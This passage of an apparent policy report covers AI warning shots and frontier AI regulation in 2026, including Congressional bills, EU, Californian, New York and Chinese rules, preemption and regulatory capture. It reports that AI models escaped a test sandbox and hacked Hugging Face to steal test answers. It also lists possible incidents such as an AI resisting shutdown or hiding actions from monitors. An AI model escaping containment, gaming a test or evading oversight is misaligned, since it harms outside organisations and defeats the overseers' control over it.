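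A change of government thus achieved what the pandemic alone had not. If the same happens with AI, elections may do more than incidents to make governments act, and the resulting rules may disappoint many of the experts who asked for them.

### Whether companies would react instead

Several people who answered Soares had never expected a warning shot to help by prompting governments to act. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, hoped one would change the behaviour of AI companies already sensitive to the risk. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought it would show that the danger was real, so that more people would work on alignment and companies would be more willing to adopt the resulting techniques.

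Two participants estimated how likely a warning shot was and whether it would help. Thomas Larsen put the chance of one at under 10 per cent. If one did occur, he gave an 80 per cent chance that the world would put more resources into alignment and be more careful with capabilities, and a 70 per cent chance that this would be enough, or 56 per cent for both. Eli Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75 per cent. But if one occurred, he gave only a 50 per cent chance that safety researchers would have a good plan ready, 35 per cent that they would have the influence to get it carried out, and 5 per cent that it would then turn disaster into success. The chance that all three would happen is therefore less than 1 per cent.

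The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Lifland was considering only worlds that were otherwise heading for disaster. But most of the gap comes from the last step. Larsen thought a careful world would probably solve alignment, while Lifland thought even a good plan, well executed, would rarely be enough. People can therefore agree about how governments and companies would behave after a warning shot and still disagree about whether one is worth hoping for.

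### Amodei on speed

Even a government that notices and cares may be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to act. He thought one or two more years of similar progress would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that governments' early steps were at least a year behind.

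Amodei attributed some of this to uncertainty rather than slowness. In 2023 and 2024, he argued, nobody knew what form the worst risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had made that mistake in its own voluntary rules. It therefore supported disclosure laws first and began asking for binding tests only when it thought the risks had become clear. This account suits Anthropic because it explains why a company that warned of catastrophe did not ask for stricter rules sooner, but it also describes a real difficulty. Legislators who wait until a danger is well understood and then take three years to pass a law will act three years late, even if each step was sensible.

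He was more hopeful about the immediate future. He thought politicians had become unusually willing to act because the dangers had become visible and the public was turning against an unregulated industry.

### The Hugging Face breach

About six weeks later, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes what happened. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system. The models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to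 its own work.

The incident fits the usual idea of a warning shot fairly well. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that an event is most likely to change behaviour if it is timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. The breach was sudden, and it came early enough for governments to respond. But it killed nobody, and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face, so it was much less visceral than a pandemic.

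Even so, people drew very different lessons from it. In 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed some users, the writer Gwern said that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact". A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes his explanation that some people will see a warning where others see a minor bug that a developer can easily patch. Hardly anyone called the breach minor, but Gwern's point still applied because people disagreed about the remedy. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called it possibly the first incident of its kind and said it proved that every defender should have broad access to AI. OpenAI argued that models skilled at hacking could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers did, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Some members of Congress concluded that officials should be able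 to switch such models off.

The breach also shows how much governments depend on companies to tell them what happened. Hugging Face had reported an intrusion to law enforcement, but it was OpenAI that linked the intrusion to its own models. In September Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. If a model misbehaved entirely within its developer's computers, outsiders might never hear of it.

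### The response in Washington

Politicians reacted almost at once. By 23 July, House members had proposed two bipartisan bills, one to let federal officials shut down dangerous models and the other to require independent audits. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) also reported that Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the incident. By the end of the month, AI company employees had published their petition on slowing development, and Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) had called the breach a "historic inflection point" and asked for an investigation.

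A second wave came in September, and only part of it was about Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving and accused both the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), his resignation was the main reason for talks between the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune on a safety bill. People who knew about the talks saw the bill as the only realistic chance of legislation before the November elections. Another Republican senator, Josh Hawley, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach.

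The administration had noticed the warnings, but it was more afraid of losing to China. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

Later that month Trump signed an accord with the heads of the leading companies: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It left room for later regulation but dealt mostly with steps such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The accord had no penalties, which was a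 modest result given that the companies had spent the month asking for outside restraint.

The public was more worried than the accord suggests. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

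The exit poll helps answer the objection that people who tell pollsters they want AI rules forget about them when they vote. It is weaker evidence that voters feared losing control of AI, because the question also covered data centres, which many people dislike for raising electricity prices. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the Democrats might have won the House without the issue.

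By early December Congress had passed no binding law on the safety of frontier AI. Several AI bills and drafts were circulating, some with support from both parties, but legislators had not agreed on the core of a law or on whether it should override state laws (preemption). More than two dozen House members had joined a new AI safety caucus. To protect their jurisdictions, some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a proposed special committee on AI.

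California moved faster. By mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills on independent assessment and auditing, but the state has until January 2029 to set up its register of AI auditors.

### How the predictions fared

Governments did notice the breach, so Schubert was right and Hobbhahn's story was wrong, at least about the first such incident. Two days after the disclosure there were bills in the House, and more than four months later legislators were still citing AI systems that had gone rogue. It is harder to say how much of this the breach caused, because Coxon's resignation, a run of striking new models and a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive also kept AI in the news.

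People who expected a warning shot to change how the companies behave can also claim to have been partly right. A commenter on Soares's post had set up a prediction market on whether a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. It stood at 7 per cent, which now looks far too low. OpenAI shut down the research model involved and restricted access to it, and later paused parts of its frontier development. But on 3 September, about six weeks after the disclosure, it released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a generational leap.

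Most of the public was concerned that AI was moving too fast, but the president still resisted anything that might hinder the industry. The argument that AI had no entrenched opponent like the NIH is weaker now, because AI companies fill that role. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out in September that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, even as its leaders called for restraint.

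Soares would have predicted the absence of a federal law, but it is too early to count this heavily in his favour. Congress often takes longer than four and a half months to respond to a shock, as these examples show.

| Shock | Federal law that followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts | 8 months |
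| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act on banking | 22 months |

The table makes Congress look more responsive than it is, because it leaves out shocks that led to no law. COVID-19, for example, has still not led to a law banning gain-of-function research. But several of the shocks it includes did far more damage than the Hugging Face breach, so a quick law in 2026 would have been surprising.

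The comparison also makes Amodei's complaint hard to dismiss. If Congress took as long over AI as it did over banking, a law would arrive in May 2028. Amodei expects his country of geniuses between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Strong rules could therefore come before 2035, as Barnett predicts, and still be too late.

However, governments can also act without their legislatures. In the two months before the breach, the Trump administration restricted frontier models without a new law. Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The gain-of-function ban, which came from an executive order, did not need a new law either. Governments can evidently move quickly when an official already has the power and wants to use it, so the criticism that they are slow applies mainly to measures that need a new law.

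A new statute will be easier to pass in the Congress that meets in January, but its passage is far from certain. Nat Purser, who works on policy for a group that supports compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential" there and is more optimistic than she was a year ago. Democrats will still need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. They will also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. An override would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

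## What national laws require of frontier developers

The European Union, China, California and New York have all adopted binding rules that apply to frontier AI, though Congress has not yet acted. Regulating frontier AI is therefore possible, contrary to what some pessimists claim. A more defensible objection is that the rules governments manage to pass are too weak to matter.

How much a national law constrains frontier developers depends largely on what it lets officials do. A developer that has to disclose information about a model can still decide whether to go ahead with it, unless officials have the power to stop it. Even officials who can take a model off the market may have no say over how the developer trains it or uses it internally.

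### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk. Developers must test these models, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. They must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

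These duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, or order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

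Amendments to the EU's AI Act postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is built into a regulated product, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

The AI Office used those powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not announced any fines so far.

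In October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient. But the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the law. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they start to apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

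The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Until it grows, the office will depend heavily on the information developers choose to share.

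### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion.

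New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

Neither law lets officials stop a model. Each developer writes its own safety framework, so a developer that openly tolerated a high risk could comply. Disclosure can still change behaviour, because employees, journalists and investors can compare what a company promised with what it did. It also gives a government some of the information it would need to write a stricter law.

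### China

China's binding rules are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Some services must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before launch. After launch, providers must control content, protect users and label what the AI generates. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and in serious cases they can suspend a service. Other penalties come from existing laws on data and cybersecurity.

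A separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, covers the dangers that most worry safety researchers, including recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments. It also calls for developers to check safety during training, but the framework is only guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, pointed out in an interview with The Indian Express that it gives outside evaluators no right to monitor a model continuously during training.

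Chinese companies therefore have binding duties when they offer services to the public, regardless of what their models can do. These duties largely wouldn't apply to a company that built a dangerous model and used it only internally. Zhao added that releasing a model's weights (the trained numbers needed to run it) for anyone to download may not clearly count as providing a service either.

The table sorts these rules by how much power they give officials, starting with the least.

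| Rules | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Nobody, since it is guidance | None | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers, defined much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
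| China's Interim Measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | Yes, as a public service |
| EU AI Act | Developers offering models with systemic risk in the EU | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | Yes, on the EU market |

### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It combines disclosure requirements with a power to stop a model. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it at release and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also need a public safety framework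 and a yearly audit.

The bill would require the largest developers, those with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, to hire a licensed outside body and give it access to their unredacted records at any time. If that body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

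The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. Developers that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Unlike the European and Chinese rules, the bill would clearly let officials intervene before a model reached the public.

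The bill also has some less obvious weaknesses:

- The outside bodies would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model promised benefits worth $2 trillion and carried a 10 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster. It would pass, because the expected loss is only $1 trillion.
- Officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but could not lower it as algorithms improve.
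- Emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This could rule out improvised measures, such as the use of export controls in June 2026, if officials justified them on that ground.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require some companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI systems. It would cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of compute, and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut its system down, and a company that defied the order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would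 have to obey in the meantime.

To qualify under Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI kill switch bill, an incident must already have happened, and outside structured testing. Qualifying incidents include a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally killing at least ten people. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill just after the Hugging Face breach became public. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), however, the bill might not cover a similar case, because that breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu wants the bill passed before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

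A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals could face 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need permission to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them.

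A court might struggle to say what the bill bans. Under the summary, a system counts as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a much weaker standard than surpassing humans in nearly every domain, and someone could argue that existing models already meet it. A second test is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody could safely confirm it by experiment.

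The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would take effect whether or not it reaches any. Anyone who thinks the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma will see this as giving up the race. The Associated Press described the bill as unlikely to pass when Sanders and Casar introduced it in September, and it is still in committee. Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that one of his allies, Representative Ro Khanna, plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

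### A floor or a ceiling

A federal law could override state laws on frontier AI by setting either a floor or a ceiling on what developers must do. States could demand more than a floor but not more than a ceiling, even if Congress then left its own rules unchanged for a decade.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would set a ceiling on developers' duties in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing and reporting incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as the kind of law the Act would displace. For example, a state could not require a developer to get a safety certificate before training a model, but it could still protect children from chatbots and regulate how businesses use AI.

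An earlier draft in June would have preempted a wider range of state laws, but only for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, who runs an advocacy group for AI safeguards, calling preemption a "generational mistake". The July bill was narrower but had no expiry date. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum, though she has not released the new text.

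Technology companies want one national rule. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argued at a debate that conflicting state requirements burden smaller firms most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

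The argument about small firms is reasonable for rules on chatbots or hiring software but weak for frontier safety laws, which place most of their duties on a few of the world's richest companies. The California law and the FRONTIER Act also share a compute threshold and much of their vocabulary, so a developer would not need a separate compliance department for each.

A ceiling isn't always worse for safety than a floor. The FRONTIER Act would require closer outside scrutiny than SB 53 or the RAISE Act and would add a power to stop a model, so a safety advocate might accept giving up those two laws in exchange. The risk is that the federal rules would become outdated, or a hostile administration would not enforce them, and states would be unable to fill the gap. A floor avoids this risk but makes lawsuits over which law is stricter more likely. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is tighter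 than California's usual 15 days, but a law with a tighter deadline might cover fewer kinds of incident.

Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws without substantial federal rules to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds.

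### How Utah's bill failed

The administration also lobbied a state legislature directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed an AI Transparency Act, HB 286. Its heaviest duties would have fallen on developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earned at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan, and a child-protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors were likely to access. The bill would also have required incident reports within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue, but it would not have given the state power to stop a model.

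On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says a House committee unanimously supported the bill, but it died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it.

The White House had no legal power to block the bill, and bills fail in state senates for many reasons. But the president had told legislators in his own party that no amendment would satisfy him, which made it politically risky for them to continue. The episode supports the pessimists because HB 286 required so little. If a Republican legislature could not pass a disclosure law much like California's, it would have been very unlikely to pass a law granting the power to halt development.

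Fiefia still won his June primary against a sitting state senator, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. The federal government can also put pressure on a state over a law it has already passed. Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination. In May the state replaced it with a weaker version while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

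### Whether the pessimism is too American

China has regulated AI for years, Japan passed an AI law in 2025, and South Korea's took effect in January 2026. Some supporters of regulation cite these laws against the common claim that no country will regulate AI because it would lose to China. They think people who call regulation impossible are generalizing from US politics. They also argue that researchers who once called for binding law and now settle for voluntary standards have given up on something other countries are already doing, and that these researchers would not accept voluntary standards for food or cars.

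Laws in one large market can also change what companies do elsewhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". A company must meet European rules to sell in Europe, and if making a separate product for Europe is expensive, it may follow those rules everywhere. The effect should be especially strong for some frontier safety measures, because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it worldwide. If European rules lead it to test that model for dangerous abilities or protect it from theft, Americans benefit too. The effect should be weaker for labels and content filters, which a company can switch on country by country.

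There is some evidence that governments are coordinating through parallel laws. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed its code of practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the AI Office also sent requests for information to Chinese companies. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and the FRONTIER Act borrows from both.

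The pessimists' best reply is that no law in force limits how capable a model may become. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations only determine which developers have duties. A company can train a model with a hundred times the threshold compute if it does the required tests and paperwork. Developers that follow the European code must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not proceed beyond it, but each largely sets its own limit.

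China's example is also weaker than it looks because its binding rules mostly govern the content AI produces for the public, which the government wanted to control anyway. The rules do little to slow the training of more powerful models, so they show that a country can regulate AI during a race, but not that it will accept falling behind. Not every AI law restrains developers, either; Japan's, for example, has no fines.

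The Brussels effect has a similar limit, because a company will follow European rules only while access to the European market is worth more than the cost of compliance. Most developers will pay for extra testing to keep that access. But if the EU ordered developers to stop building more capable models, a company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions might leave Europe instead.

Defenders of the existing laws can answer that a limit would need much of what these laws create, including reporting channels, legal definitions and officials who understand the models. States might also tighten the rules later, as Amodei has argued they should, but events in California and New York give some reason to doubt that they will. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor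 Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature put a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul had it removed before the law took effect.

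## Whether state action could make matters worse

Some critics fear strong AI laws more than weak ones, and they give four main reasons why governments should not restrain AI. Politicians may have the wrong incentives, companies may shape the rules to suit themselves, officials may abuse the power to stop a model, and a government convinced that AI is powerful may try to own it. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. For example, requiring officials to get a court's permission before stopping a model would make it harder for a president to punish a company he dislikes, but it would also help a reckless company stall.

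### What politicians have reason to care about

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argues in his 2024 essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that, because of governments' incentives, their involvement would probably make the most dangerous parts of AI worse while limiting its benefits. He accepts that some rules against misuse, in which people do harm with AI, would be reasonable. But he expects governments to add many costly ones, because small, well-organised groups lobby harder than the scattered public. He also expects governments to neglect misalignment. Most of the people a global catastrophe would harm live outside any one country, and many have not been born, so a politician gains few votes by preventing it. Governments also compete with each other, sometimes violently, which gives them strong reasons to push AI forward for their own purposes.

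Part of this argument assumes the danger is remote. But Amodei expects his "country of geniuses" by 2028, within the current presidential term, and a misaligned superintelligence would kill the president's own voters. Even a short-sighted politician has reason to prevent that if he believes the danger is real. Tabarrok's point about competition is stronger, as Bessent showed when he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

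Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that the people calling for regulation already knew how often it goes wrong, but wanted to try it because they thought a world without it was in even more danger. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. Another participant disagreed, saying that people who think everything is doomed should try not to do any damage, since their best hope is that they are wrong. He thought the rules the most worried people wanted had a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism, or of giving responsibility for alignment to governments that would be worse at it than companies.

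Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous unregulated AI is. Suppose a strict regime halves the risk of extinction but adds a 10 per cent chance of something comparably bad, such as a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks the original risk is 80 per cent would expect the regime to lower the total risk to about 50 per cent, while someone who thinks it is 10 per cent would expect the total to rise to about 15. With these invented numbers, the regime is worth having only if the original risk is above 20 per cent. So people who agree about how badly governments behave can still disagree about whether to involve them.

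Another objection was that people would die while waiting for AI's benefits. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 per cent of people died each year. If advanced AI would end all those deaths at once, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to help people now alive. A supporter of a pause guessed that a year at the right moment would cut it by more than ten points. The objector, who put the total risk at not much above 10 per cent, found such a large cut hard to believe, though he thought a pause might still cut the risk by more than 0.7 points.

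At minimum, Kokotajlo wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do, what goals and constraints the systems are supposed to have, and why anyone should believe the systems have them. This would make a secret project harder to run, and it would expose weak safety arguments without officials having to decide which arguments were good. He worried that more complicated rules about testing would slow every company except the largest ones, which most needed slowing.

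### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion a year to one company and costs 200 million people $10 a year each. The public loses twice what the company gains, but hardly anyone will spend a day fighting over $10, while the company can afford many lobbyists. Officials also rely on the industry for information, and some hope to work there later. Their reliance on it for information is unusually strong in AI because most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

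The largest AI companies might capture regulation by asking for rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, or by supporting weak rules that displace stronger ones. People have long suspected Anthropic of the first. When Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to have legal power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in his company's dominance.

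The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, is a test of whether state action could make matters worse. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill turns the company's June framework into legislative language. That framework covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending exceeds $1 billion, so it would exempt nearly every start-up. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objected that the draft's lower threshold for a frontier system could affect much of Silicon Valley, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). But most critics said the bill required too little of large companies, including Anthropic.

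CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but no other part of the federal government could suspend one. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The law would also override some state rules.

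Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collected other objections, including one from Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate. Calvin thought the draft would take away state courts' power to halt a model and set an absurdly high bar for the federal court that replaced them. The federal judge would have to consider the harm that a halt might do to the developer.

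Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable". He liked its provisions for continuing audits but judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its emergency powers and especially its power to write detailed rules. He was also surprised that evaluators would not need a government licence. He expected unlicensed evaluators to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

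### Capture or sincere support

Some of the evidence against Anthropic is weaker than it seems. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but a company that sincerely wanted a strict law would also lobby for it. The article also criticises the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, and Anthropic says it took them from California law.

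The weak emergency power can also be read in two ways. In June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, so the company had both a commercial reason to fear such a power and an honest reason to think officials would abuse it. Bullock made this point himself. Even someone who takes AI risk seriously might want a weaker shutdown power if they distrust the president who would hold it.

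Distrust of the president explains the rest of the draft less well. If Anthropic feared the White House, it had reason to leave power with state courts and legislatures, but the draft would take some of that power away. That fear also doesn't explain why the evaluators would be unlicensed. Anthropic's framework had said that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, thought the draft fell short of those measures.

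In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team and defended the draft as an early text for discussion. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any law that doesn't limit regulation, so a realistic bill has to deal with preemption. The draft would let a court halt a model that the developer was using only internally, and would require a report when a model broke out and got into outside systems. Cimino promised to revise the language on state powers, reconsider the thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

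Congress may indeed be unwilling to pass a federal law unless it preempts state laws. But Mowshowitz replied that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what to aim for, and Anthropic had asked for less than the compromise already under discussion. That looks more like protecting its business than seeking the strongest law it could get, though an overcautious lobbying team might have written the same text.

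Better evidence would come from Anthropic acting against its own interests, for example by supporting a stricter bill written by someone else, accepting government licensing of evaluators, or backing a rule that hurt it more than its competitors. It did endorse California's SB 53, which applies to Anthropic itself, in September 2025, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported. But that is only weak evidence, because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure.

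So far the episode shows an attempt to influence a law rather than a captured government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that within days of the leak the company promised changes. Publicity worked this time, but only because someone leaked the draft. The risk of capture is a good argument against a weak federal law that removes stronger state laws, because that could leave the public worse off than having no federal law. It does not show that governments should stay out, since companies would then write all of their own rules.

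### The summer of improvised licensing

Anthropic's fear of a shutdown power came from experience. These were the main events of 2026:

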